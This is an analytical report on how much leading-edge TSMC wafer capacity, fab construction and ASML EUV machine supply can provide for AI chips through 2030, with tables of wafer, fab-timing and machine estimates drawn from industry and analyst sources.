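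These rental prices date from March 2026 and don't guarantee that use will keep growing faster than efficiency. In October, TSMC argued that open models, which anyone can download, would make AI cheaper to use and so increase demand for chips. The rental prices are consistent with that argument, but TSMC has an obvious interest in making it. Rental prices for older chips are a good early indicator of weak demand, because they would probably fall before TSMC's revenue did.

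Wei said in July that he expected strong demand through 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether it would dip along the way.

### How earlier forecasts performed

TSMC's own forecasts for 2026 were too low. In January it expected revenue to grow by close to 30%, and in July by slightly more than 40%. In October it raised the forecast to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The first and last forecasts differ by about $17 billion in revenue. Analysts' estimates were also too low. TSMC's October forecast for the fourth quarter was 6% above their average.

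Morgan Stanley, by contrast, overestimated demand. It forecast 688,000 wafers for 2025, about 70% above Epoch AI's estimate of actual use. The two errors don't cancel out, because the bank was forecasting wafers and TSMC was forecasting revenue. TSMC also has good reason to choose a number it can beat, and Wei has called the company's forecasts conservative.

SemiAnalysis's forecast that AI will use 86% of N3 output in 2027 remains untested, and its assumption that TSMC will reach 150,000 N3 wafers per month may already be out of date. If TSMC reaches 180,000 per month, the 1.55 million AI wafers calculated for 2027 would be 72% of N3 output. If AI buyers took all the additional wafers, their share would rise to 88%.

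## Finding more wafers in existing fabs

TSMC's existing fabs could supply roughly 0.5 to 1 million more N3 wafers for AI in 2027 than in 2026, when AI uses about 1.1 million. Most of the increase would come from capacity that TSMC added during 2026 and from phone and PC makers buying fewer N3 wafers, with less from faster machines and converted lines. According to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a new fab takes two to three years to build, so a customer who wants more wafers within a year depends mainly on existing fabs.

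### How much N3 capacity TSMC has

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for each node. It gives only a combined figure for its six largest 300 mm sites, over 13 million wafers a year, which covers everything from 130 nm to 2 nm. Figures for N3 alone come from companies that sell TSMC machines and materials, interviews with industry insiders, and analysts' models.

*TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of Taiwanese press reports, states that TSMC recently shared its 2027 expansion plans with suppliers. *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (TechNode, 2026) and *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (TrendForce, 2026) both cite supply-chain sources. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026) summarizes an interview with an unnamed expert.

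| Date | N3 wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 120,000 to 130,000 | 정 |
| End of 2025 | More than 150,000 | Global Semi Research |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly 150,000 | TrendForce |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000 to 175,000 | TechNode |
| Early in the fourth quarter of 2026 | 180,000 | TrendForce |
| Mid-2027 | 210,000 | 정 |

TSMC's revenue can be used to check these reports. Figures in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* imply that about 85% of TSMC's 2025 revenue came from wafers. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from N3 in the last quarter of 2025. Dividing that by SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000 wafers for the quarter gives a price of about $20,800 per wafer, which the next table applies to 2026.

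| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | N3 share of wafer revenue | N3 revenue | Implied wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | 25% | $7.6 billion | 122,000 |
| Second | $40.2 billion | 30% | $10.3 billion | 164,000 |
| Third | $46.7 billion | 33% | $13.1 billion | 210,000 |

The second-quarter result is within TechNode's range. It would also match TrendForce's lower figure if the average price had risen by about 10%. The third-quarter result is higher than any capacity reported for that time, and price increases probably explain much of the difference. 董 reports in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* that TSMC raised some N3 prices by up to 15% for the second half of the year. If every N3 wafer cost 15% more, the third-quarter figure would be 183,000 per month.

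The starting price of an N3 wafer is also uncertain. TrendForce has relayed estimates of about $20,000 and of $25,000 to $27,000. At $26,000, TSMC would have shipped only 103,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025, well below the reported capacity. Revenue is therefore better evidence for the reported growth than for any exact level.

Global Semi Research's higher figure for 2025 is harder to accept. Its forecast assumes that Fab 18, TSMC's main N3 site in Tainan, has eight phases (sections with their own cleanrooms) that each make 25,000 N3 wafers per month. But Tom's Hardware counts four phases for N5 and four for N3. At 25,000 each, all eight would make 200,000 wafers per month, but TSMC was shipping about 320,000 from the two nodes at the end of 2025, so the phases must be more productive than the forecast assumes. TSMC's *台積公司舉辦3奈米量產暨擴廠典禮 締造先進製程重要里程碑* (2022), a press release from the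 start of N3 production, puts each phase's cleanroom at 58,000 square meters, twice the size of a standard logic fab's.

The calculations below use 180,000 wafers per month for the end of 2026. They don't use the 210,000 expected by mid-2027, because a new fab in Tainan should start production in the first half of that year and could account for some of the increase.

### Converting N5 machines

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches the planned level. It made an exception for N3 in 2026 and is adding capacity partly by converting N5 machines in Taiwan. This works because N3 can use 85 to 90% of the N5 machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Conversion also uses existing cleanroom space, and Chiam and colleagues consider the lack of such space the main obstacle to adding N3 capacity.

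Every wafer has to pass through every step, so a line with only 90% of the machines it needs can't make 90% of its normal output. Before a converted line can run N3, TSMC must buy the remaining machines, install them and test the whole process again. Wccftech's *TSMC reportedly converting its 4nm node capacity into 3nm chip production lines* puts the conversion time at 6 to 12 months. N3 also has more steps than N5, so a converted line probably makes fewer wafers than before unless TSMC adds more machines.

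TSMC loses N5 output when it converts a line to N3. If a line making 20,000 N5 wafers per month stopped for nine months before starting N3 production, TSMC would lose 180,000 wafers. Converting machines gradually would reduce this loss.

AI chips use some of those N5 wafers. A thousand Blackwells, including their CPUs and switches, take up to 65 N5-family wafers, so 20,000 wafers are enough for about 308,000 Blackwells. The same number of N3 wafers would be enough for 125,000 Rubins at the high estimate of 160 wafers per thousand. Those Rubins would provide 42% more computing than the Blackwells in FP8 but 35% less in BF16. At the low estimate of 70, the wafers would be enough for 286,000 Rubins, which would provide more computing than the Blackwells in both formats.

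AI chip production doesn't fall if another customer gives up the N5 wafers. AI uses about 400,000 N5-family wafers a year, a sixth of world output, so other customers have plenty to give up, but they may not do so willingly. TweakTown's *TSMC's entire 3nm and 5nm production expected to be '100% booked'* described both nodes as fully booked for 2026. Phone chips have since become a possible source, because MediaTek and Qualcomm cut their 4 nm production by 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, according to Wccftech. If that is a monthly reduction, it would free an entire line for conversion, but a one-time cut would free the line for only about a month.

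So far, N5 output doesn't seem to have fallen much. Estimated the same way as for N3, N5 revenue was about $11 billion in each of the first three quarters of 2026, slightly more than at the end of 2025, though higher prices could hide a small decline in output. TSMC's first Arizona fab, which makes N4 chips, is also helping to sustain output by increasing its capacity 1.8-fold in 2026.

Moving machines between N3 and N5 barely changes the two nodes' combined capacity, which makes it a useful measure. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is increasing this combined capacity by an average of 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. At that rate, it would grow from 320,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to 400,000 at the end of 2026. N3 could then reach 180,000 wafers per month without a reduction in N5.

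### Sharing work between fabs

TSMC also runs some N3 steps in fabs built for older nodes. According to Global Semi Research, N5 and N3 share some equipment for their later steps, so TSMC has moved some of this work to Fab 15B in Taichung. This frees machines in Fab 18 for wafers at earlier stages.

Fab 15B had long used only about 70% of its capacity before it began filling up at the end of 2025. It now runs at full load, processing 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day, so the spare 30%, roughly 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, is already in use. That spare capacity could never have produced as many additional N3 wafers, because Fab 15B does only part of the work on each one. Fab 18 has to complete the most demanding layers, and its capacity for those layers limits the total.

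TSMC is also installing N3 machines in part of Fab 15B. Global Semi Research expected this project to add 25,000 wafers per month within a year, using the existing cleanroom and staff. Its forecast seems to count these wafers twice, once in the total for the end of 2026 and again in the increase for 2027. Since the project was already under way in January 2026, the 180,000 figure may include some or all of these wafers.

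Clearing out older fabs is unlikely to add N3 wafers within a year. TSMC plans to wind down Fab 2, which uses 150 mm wafers, and Fab 5, which uses 200 mm wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge products. The machines in these fabs can't process the 300 mm wafers used for N3. TSMC has not announced N3 production at either site, and the space may be more useful for packaging or testing.

### Getting more from each machine

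A machine's output depends on how many hours it runs and how many wafers it processes per hour. TSMC uses software to schedule wafers so that machines spend less time waiting, and to find settings that process wafers faster without damaging them. It also monitors the condition of the processing chambers to avoid cleaning them too early. By using AI to compare machine settings, TSMC has cut the time needed to prepare new machines for volume production by more than 20%.

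TSMC hasn't said how many extra wafers these changes provide. The gain depends on the slowest group of machines. If lithography limits a line, cleaning an etching machine less often adds no wafers. A 5% improvement in the machines that limit N3 would add 9,000 wafers per month at the current rate.

Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to run above 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because a rating normally allows time for maintenance, breakdowns and test wafers. TSMC can postpone some maintenance or run fewer tests, but both increase the risk of defects or a longer stoppage later.

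Wafers also wait longer when machines are busier. In a simple queue, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the machine is busy. Raising u from 85% to 95% increases output by 12% but more than triples the wait. TSMC can ship more wafers each month by keeping its machines busier, though each wafer takes longer to finish.

### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

The largest source of extra AI wafers is the output that other customers now buy. In the scenario used earlier to check wafers per Rubin, Chiam and colleagues move part of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026 to AI:

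| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Additional Rubins | or additional TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | About 0.1 million | About 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | About 0.7 million | About 1.5 million |

These chips would also need packaging and memory, which the scenario doesn't guarantee.

Phone demand weakened mainly because memory became more expensive and phone makers passed the cost on to buyers. AI contributed to the price increase, since each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders expecting low single-digit growth in phone sales, but by March 2026 Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a decline of more than 10%.

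If phone sales fell by 12% instead of growing by 3%, phone makers would need about 15% fewer wafers than planned. That would free 64,000 N3 wafers, enough for 0.4 million Rubins at 160 wafers per thousand. The real gain would probably be smaller, because N3 chips go mostly into expensive phones. Wei said in April that the phone market had softened but that high-end models continued to do better.

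Many phone chips are moving off N3 anyway. Apple used the node for its A17 to A19 iPhone processors, and TrendForce expected later iPhones to switch to 2 nm. Phone companies that can't get enough N3 wafers may also move to N2 early or keep selling older models for longer.

PC makers could free some wafers too. Intel's next desktop processor, Nova Lake, will use Intel's own 18A process and TSMC's N2X, according to 董, which should reduce Intel's need for N3. Apple could move some of its basic Mac chips to Intel. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that moving a fifth of them would bring Intel $630 million at $18,000 per wafer, or about 35,000 wafers. The move is unlikely to help much within a year because Apple would first have to adapt the chips to Intel's process and test them.

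Accounts differ on how TSMC divides scarce wafers. Wei said in April that TSMC doesn't "play favorites", but Chiam and colleagues write that AI customers get clear priority over consumer electronics. Price may partly determine who gets the wafers. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reports that buyers of high-performance computing chips will have to pay 10 to 15% extra for capacity beyond their original volumes. An AI company can probably absorb that more easily than a phone maker.

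Reallocating wafers to AI adds less to its supply as its share of output grows. With AI at 59% of N3 output, moving a quarter of the other wafers to AI would increase its supply by 17%. At the 86% share that SemiAnalysis projects for 2027, the same shift would add only 4%, and moving all the other wafers would add 16%.

The 86% figure already includes phones moving to N2, so adding those wafers to it would count them twice. It may also be too high. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues projected that Nvidia would use more N3 wafers than Apple by the last quarter of 2027. If AI had 86% of N3 throughout that year, Apple could have at most 14%, and Nvidia would probably pass it much sooner. The January and March models both come from SemiAnalysis, whose view of AI demand changed quickly between them.

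### Adding up one year's extra wafers

The final calculation compares AI's N3 supply in 2026 and 2027, assuming no new fabs. By the earlier estimate for the higher capacity plan, AI used 1.09 million of TSMC's 1.85 million N3 wafers in 2026, which left 760,000 for other buyers. If TSMC ran at 180,000 wafers per month throughout 2027, it would produce 2.16 million, 310,000 more than in 2026.

The other lines in the table use these assumptions:

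- Faster machines, running above rated capacity and help from other fabs together raise output by 2 to 6%.
- TSMC converts enough N5 machines for 20,000 N3 wafers per month. They start production in July 2027 in the high case and after the end of the year in the low case.
- In the low case, AI gets only a quarter of the 437,000 phone wafers. In the high case, other buyers are left with 14% of the 2.16 million, or about 300,000.
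- AI customers get all the additional output.

| Source of extra N3 wafers for AI in 2027 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A full year at the end-2026 rate | 310,000 | 310,000 |
| More output from existing machines | 40,000 | 130,000 |
| Converted N5 machines | 0 | 120,000 |
| Space in older fabs | 0 | 0 |
| Wafers from phones, PCs and other buyers | 110,000 | 460,000 |
| **Total** | **460,000** | **1,020,000** |

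The total counts wafer starts, so some of the wafers would leave the fab in 2028. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, they would supply 8 to 19 gigawatts of Rubins. Conversion would also remove at least 120,000 N5 wafers in the high case. If all of those would have gone to AI, the net gain in leading-edge wafers would be at most about 900,000.

Existing fabs couldn't provide another increase of this size in 2028. The 310,000 wafers from a full year at the higher rate are a one-time gain, and in the high case other buyers would have only about 300,000 N3 wafers left to give up.

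## Timing the wafers from new fabs

If TSMC decides today to build another fab, almost no AI chips from that fab will be in servers before 2029. Most of the gains from existing fabs come only once, so supply in 2028 depends largely on fabs that TSMC is already building. On TSMC's April 2026 earnings call, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to its planned output.

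### The stages of building a fab

A chipmaker first chooses a site, designs the fab and applies for permits. Builders then put up the outer shell and fit out the cleanroom inside it. A large fab can have 40,000 square meters of cleanroom and 2,000 machines, according to a Semiconductor Digest report on a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte. Each machine has about 50 connections for power, water, gases and chemicals, or around 100,000 across the fab.

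Once machines are in place, engineers qualify the process by running test wafers and adjusting the machines until the new line makes chips as reliably as an established one. Volume production can begin before all the machines have arrived, and output rises over the next year or two as TSMC installs the rest.

Published figures often combine several stages, so some of the durations in this table come from subtracting one figure from another.

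| Stage | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | 8 months or more in the United States |
| Shell and cleanroom | 9 to 12 months in Taiwan, 18 to 21 in the United States |
| Machine installation and qualification | 9 to 12 months |
| Ramp to full output | 1 to 2 years |
| Each wafer's time in the fab | 3 to 4 months |

The installation time comes from TSMC's second Arizona fab, where crews were installing machines in October 2026 to start production in the third quarter of 2027. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study of 635 fabs, found that the average time from the start of construction to production in the 2010s was 21 months in Taiwan and 30 in the United States. Subtracting 9 to 12 months for the machines gives the shell and cleanroom times in the table. Blaschitz gives 38 months for a US fab including permits and design, which suggests that those steps take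 about 8 months, although the two sources cover different fabs.

TSMC doesn't publish how long an N3 wafer spends in the fab. Its inventory equaled 82 days of costs in the third quarter of 2026, but this figure covers every node and includes materials and finished wafers. The timing of N2 revenue is a better indication. TSMC listed no N2 revenue for the quarter after volume production began, and first listed it in the second quarter of 2026, at 3% of wafer revenue. This delay is consistent with a few months in the fab and a slow start to production.

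By Wei's figures, a fab that TSMC approved in December 2026 would start production between December 2028 and December 2029. The first chips would reach working servers about nine months later, and the fab would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

### Building times in Taiwan, the United States and Japan

VerWey measured the number of days from the start of construction to the start of production for fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

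| | All years | 2010 to 2020 | Fabs of at least 100,000 wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – | 666 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 | 731 |
| United States | 736 (all of the Americas) | 918 | None built |
| World | 682 | – | – |

US building times grew by 38% between the 1990s and the 2010s, while Taiwan's rose and then fell back. VerWey blames US permit rules for part of the difference. The data are a poor test of this because they exclude the time before construction starts, when a company gets many of its permits. The averages for very large fabs are also weak evidence, since Taiwan built only four of that size and Japan seven.

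The study leaves out expansions of existing sites, though TSMC builds much of its capacity that way. An expansion can use roads, power lines and suppliers already in place, so it may go faster. But many of the 635 fabs made older or simpler chips, and a leading-edge fab has more machines to install.

Blaschitz said that a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months to build and that building in the West takes twice as long. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives a Taiwanese average of 19 months from permits and design to handover. If handover means that the owner can start installing machines, production would begin after 28 to 31 months, which is consistent with Wei's two to three years.

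Recent fab projects in the United States have often been late. TrendForce reported that TSMC's first Arizona fab had slipped by a year, Samsung's Texas fab to 2025, and Intel's Ohio fab from 2025 to the end of 2026. TSMC has now moved the start of its second Arizona fab slightly earlier, which suggests it is getting faster.

### TSMC's schedule as of October 2026

On the October earnings call, Wei gave production dates for four more N3 fabs and for A14, as 张 reports.

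| Fab or node | Volume production |
|---|---|
| New N3 fab in Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona fab (N3) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another N3 fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan (N3) | 2028 |
| N2 family, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | Since late 2025, with yearly capacity more than doubling in 2027 |
| A14 | 2028, after trial production from 2027 |

TSMC announced the later Tainan fab in October, no more than about 20 months before its planned start. That is shorter than Wei's general figure, but TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement. It probably did so for the earlier Tainan fab, which it announced in April 2026 for production by June 2027. Announcement dates are therefore a poor guide to when construction began.

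Wei also said TSMC plans 13 fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. These totals include packaging plants, so multiplying them by the output of a typical wafer fab would overstate the added wafer capacity.

TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) puts N2 capacity at nearly 100,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026. TSMC's revenue makes this plausible. N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter to 8% in the third, which implies shipments of about 11,000 and 35,000 N2 wafers per month, respectively, at an assumed price of $30,000 per wafer.

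If each wafer spends a quarter in the fab, those numbers are also the wafer starts for the first and second quarters. Raising monthly starts by another 24,000 each quarter would bring them to an average of 83,000 in the fourth quarter and about 95,000 by the end of December.

On the same numbers, TSMC would start about 565,000 N2 wafers in 2026. Holding the end-of-2026 rate of 100,000 per month throughout 2027 would give 1.2 million, so TSMC could more than double N2's yearly output without adding capacity after December 2026. It will probably add some, because several N2 phases are still ramping up. Doubling is therefore a reasonable minimum for growth in yearly output, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the end-of-2026 rate and forecast 200,000 wafers per month.

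A14 will add few wafers before 2029. TSMC said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node like A14, build the capacity and ramp it up. If A14 follows N2's pattern, it will bring in little revenue for the first two quarters after volume production begins. An extra N3 fab skips the development stage because the process already works elsewhere and customers already have finished chip designs for it.

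### The Arizona commitment

In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei expected the extra money to pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants. He had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace depends on the market and customers. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) puts the full plan at six to more than ten logic fabs, plus packaging plants and a research center.

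Only the first two fabs have firm dates in the sources used here for the next table.

| Arizona fab | Status | Announced production start | Estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | In production | Fourth quarter of 2024 | – |
| Second | Machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 | – |
| Third | Under construction | – | Mid-2028 |
| Fourth | Site preparation by July 2026 | – | Early 2029 |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking in December 2026 | – | Mid-2029 |
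| Later fabs | Planned | – | After 2029 |

SemiWiki quotes TSMC on the start of the first fab. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines will start moving into the third fab in September 2027. Production would follow around mid-2028 if installation takes as long as in the second fab. The estimates for the fourth and fifth fabs add the US average of 30 months to the latest reported milestone.

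These two estimates are uncertain. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that the fifth fab has no public production date, and TSMC can leave a shell empty if demand weakens. Even on the estimated dates, neither fab would reach full output before 2030. A forecast to 2030 can include the first three fabs at close to full output, but it should count only part of the output of the fourth and fifth and exclude any capacity built with the rest of the $265 billion.

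### A fab planned now

TSMC's possible Texas fab shows how long a new site can take. In documents filed with the state, TSMC describes a $22.6 billion project in Brazos County for chips at 2 nm or below. WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) reports that construction would run from 2027 to 2031. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that the budget includes $14 billion for machines and equipment, most of it for 2030. If the ramp takes one to two years, the fab would reach full output in 2032 or 2033.

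TSMC has not decided to build it. The company told the state that a tax break is essential to the decision, and it could buy more land in Arizona instead. According to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026), the state comptroller supports the application and the local school district planned a public hearing for December 10.

A company applying for a tax break has reasons to choose a cautious schedule, so construction could go faster than the filing indicates. But production would have to start at least a year ahead of that schedule for the fab to affect supply in 2030.

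### How much one fab adds before 2029

This example follows a fab that starts production in July 2027, like the second Arizona fab. It uses these assumptions:

- The fab can make 30,000 wafers per month at full output. TSMC doesn't publish the size of its new fabs, but the eight phases of Fab 18 in Tainan seem to average somewhat more than this.
- Wafer starts rise at a steady rate and reach the full level after 18 months, the middle of Wei's range.
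- Each wafer spends one quarter in the fab. Packaging and testing take another quarter, and building and installing the server takes a third.

| Quarter | Wafers started | Wafers finished | Wafers in working servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2027 | 7,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 22,500 | 7,500 | 0 |
| First quarter of 2028 | 37,500 | 22,500 | 0 |
| Second quarter of 2028 | 52,500 | 37,500 | 7,500 |
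| Third quarter of 2028 | 67,500 | 52,500 | 22,500 |
| Fourth quarter of 2028 | 82,500 | 67,500 | 37,500 |
| **Total** | **270,000** | **187,500** | **67,500** |

If the fab ran at full output from the first day, it would start 540,000 wafers over these six quarters. The ramp halves that to 270,000, and after the later steps, chips from only 67,500 of them are in servers by the end of 2028. If AI gets 86% of those chips, the share SemiAnalysis projects for N3 in 2027, AI servers receive the chips from 58,000 wafers, about a fifth of those started. At Patel's 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, this is enough for roughly one gigawatt of Rubins.

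With a one-year ramp, 101,000 wafers would be in servers by the end of 2028, compared with 51,000 with a two-year ramp. Starting production three months late would matter even more, reducing the 67,500 to 30,000, because the delay removes the quarter with the most wafers. These figures assume normal yields from the start, which is optimistic for a new line.

The same method gives a best case for a decision made in December 2026. If TSMC built the fab in 20 months, production would start in August 2028. By the end of that year, the fab would have started about 21,000 wafers and finished about 3,000, and none of their chips would be in a working server yet.

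### What limits faster building

**Cleanroom space** is the limit with the strongest evidence. Chiam and colleagues named it the main obstacle to adding N3 capacity in 2026. When an analyst asked in April whether TSMC would build more cleanrooms in advance, Wei said the company was speeding up cleanroom construction and machine purchases.

A chipmaker can shorten the delay by building the shell early, but a building worth billions of dollars may then stand idle. Blaschitz estimates that the facility accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of a total cost above $20 billion, and VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40% of a new fab's cost. With an empty cleanroom ready, a chipmaker could start production 9 to 12 months after the machines began to arrive, if it could get them.

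TSMC could also save time by using another company's building. It is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory complex that Elon Musk plans in Texas. Wei said that TSMC would have to run any such fab itself. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) describes TSMC as open to working with the project. This would bring wafers sooner only if Terafab had a cleanroom ready before TSMC's own next site did.

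**Construction labor** limits building speed mainly outside Taiwan. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Blaschitz. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, finishing in 20 months takes an average of 9,000 to 12,000 workers, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 for finishing in 38 months. Matching Taiwan's speed in Arizona would require about twice as many people on site at once, even if they were as productive as Taiwan's workers.

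They probably are not. Blaschitz attributes Taiwan's speed mostly to experience. Builders there work from drawings with about half the detail of Western ones, because they have built the same things many times. Arizona's workforce can gain this experience as TSMC builds one fab after another. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) gives a projection of more than 40,000 construction jobs over the whole project. That total covers many years, so we can't infer from it how many workers are available at any one time.

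The supply of engineers limits TSMC's new fabs more abroad than in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis counted more than 83,000 TSMC employees, 87% of them in Taiwan. The Arizona site should eventually have over 18,000 people, equal to more than a fifth of that total. TSMC can send experienced engineers to train staff there, but those engineers then can't work on new fabs in Taiwan.

The newest nodes depend most on this group. Wei said in April that TSMC gives the newest node priority on its land in Taiwan because fab staff need to work closely with the research teams during the ramp. More spending alone would not let TSMC ramp A14 as fast in Arizona as in Taiwan.

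Land seems to be scarce in Taiwan but not in Arizona. Saving Taiwanese sites for N2 and later nodes leaves less room there for N3, which may be one reason two of the four new N3 fabs are in Arizona and Japan. Land is unlikely to be the only reason, because customers and governments also wanted production outside Taiwan. TSMC has bought a second large plot in Arizona for more fabs.

A finished fab can also have to wait for its manufacturing process to be ready. Work on TSMC's first N2 fab in Kaohsiung began in August 2022, according to TechPowerUp, but N2 entered volume production only in the last quarter of 2025, more than three years later. The N2 process was probably the last thing to be ready.

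**Electricity** is a risk to production in Taiwan, though there is little evidence that it has delayed a TSMC fab. According to VerWey, a leading-edge fab uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes, which is about 60 megawatts on average for typical American homes. At full output, the fab in the example would make enough wafers each year for 6.5 gigawatts of Rubins, so its own power use would be about 1% of what those systems need.

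The fab needs this power without interruption, and Taiwan imports much of its fuel. In April 2026, during a crisis in the Middle East, Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last through at least May, and TSMC expected no disruption in the near term. In Texas, a grid failure in February 2021 closed chip factories for several weeks and cost Samsung more than $270 million.

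Water could become a limit in a drought. VerWey cites an estimate that a modern fab uses five million gallons a day. During a severe drought in 2021, Taiwan's government took special measures to keep chipmakers supplied, and TSMC planned its own storage and treatment plants. This evidence is five years old, and nothing in TSMC's 2026 schedule points to a delay caused by water. A late cleanroom or slow installation is more likely to cause a shortfall in wafers due before 2029.

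## Checking lithography machines, packaging and memory

A new cleanroom produces no wafers until a chipmaker installs machines in it, and the wafers become AI chips only if there is enough packaging and memory. In 2027, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably limit AI chip production at least as much as N3 wafers do. EUV machines are less likely to be the main limit that year, but they could become the main limit from 2028, when more fabs are ready for them.

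### From gigawatts to EUV machines

A lithography pass exposes a whole wafer once to print the pattern for one layer. Patel says an N3 wafer needs about 70 passes, of which 20 use EUV. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines do the rest.

His estimate of the machines needed for one gigawatt of Rubins has three steps:

- The 55,000 N3 wafers take 1.1 million EUV passes. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
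- A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives roughly 590,000 passes a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, each machine completes about 65 passes an hour, averaged around the clock. Memory takes up much of this time. If the 6,000 wafers made on 5 nm also needed 20 passes each, the 170,000 DRAM wafers would account for the other 780,000 passes, or 39% of the total.

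Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. He expected ASML to make about 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, bringing the total to about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of yearly output, 700 machines could produce at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

That ceiling assumes that every machine makes chips only for AI. If phones, PCs and ordinary memory used 250 machines, the other 450 could support 129 gigawatts a year. If half of all machine time went to AI, the limit would be 100 gigawatts a year.

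Even these lower limits are fairly high compared with projected demand. The 3 to 7 million AI wafers projected for 2030 are equivalent to 49 to 115 gigawatts of Rubins, which would take 170 to 400 EUV machines. EUV would therefore restrict AI in 2030 only if demand were near the top of that range or other buyers kept most of the machines.

The 2025 wafer totals suggest that not all of the fleet is available for AI. Making that year's 3.8 million leading-edge wafers, with 20 passes each, would have taken 134 machines running at Patel's rate, about half of the fleet. The rest were presumably making memory or other chips, being used for research, or running more slowly than he assumes.

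### How many machines ASML can make

ASML has raised its plans since Patel gave his estimate in March 2026. In April, it planned at least 60 machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 in 2026, planned to add 30% to its capacity for 2027, and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts these increases at about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

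| Year | EUV machines | Extra yearly output if all went to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 19 gigawatts |
| 2027 | 85 | 24 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 110 | 31 gigawatts |

These figures cover only low-NA machines, the standard type. NA stands for numerical aperture, and a higher NA lets a machine print finer patterns. ASML also makes High-NA machines, but they expose only half as large a field at a time. A GPU die at the current reticle limit doesn't fit in that field, so a chipmaker would have to join two exposures or use smaller dies. 张 reports that TSMC plans to start using High-NA machines in 2030, so they will add little to its output before then.

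A fab that makes 30,000 N3 wafers per month needs about 13 EUV machines. The 85 machines ASML plans for 2027 could equip six or seven such fabs, but only if memory makers got none. ASML expected its memory revenue to grow by 75% in 2026 and its revenue from advanced foundry logic by 25%, so memory makers are taking a growing share of its equipment.

ASML plans to expand production of its most advanced DUV machines at the same rate as its EUV machines. This matters because an N3 wafer needs about 50 DUV passes.

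The July plan reaches Patel's 2030 production rate two years early, but the 2030 ceiling would still be near 200 gigawatts. If the fleet starts at 275 machines and production stays at 110 a year after 2028, it would reach 755 by the end of 2030, 8% more than Patel's total. Machines that arrive during 2030 would work for at most half the year on average, so the average number in use that year would be about 700, close to Patel's total.

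In July, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported that ASML's expansion might ease worries about a production bottleneck. By September, ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 machines in 2028, according to JPMorgan analysts cited in KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. In October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

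### Why ASML can't expand faster

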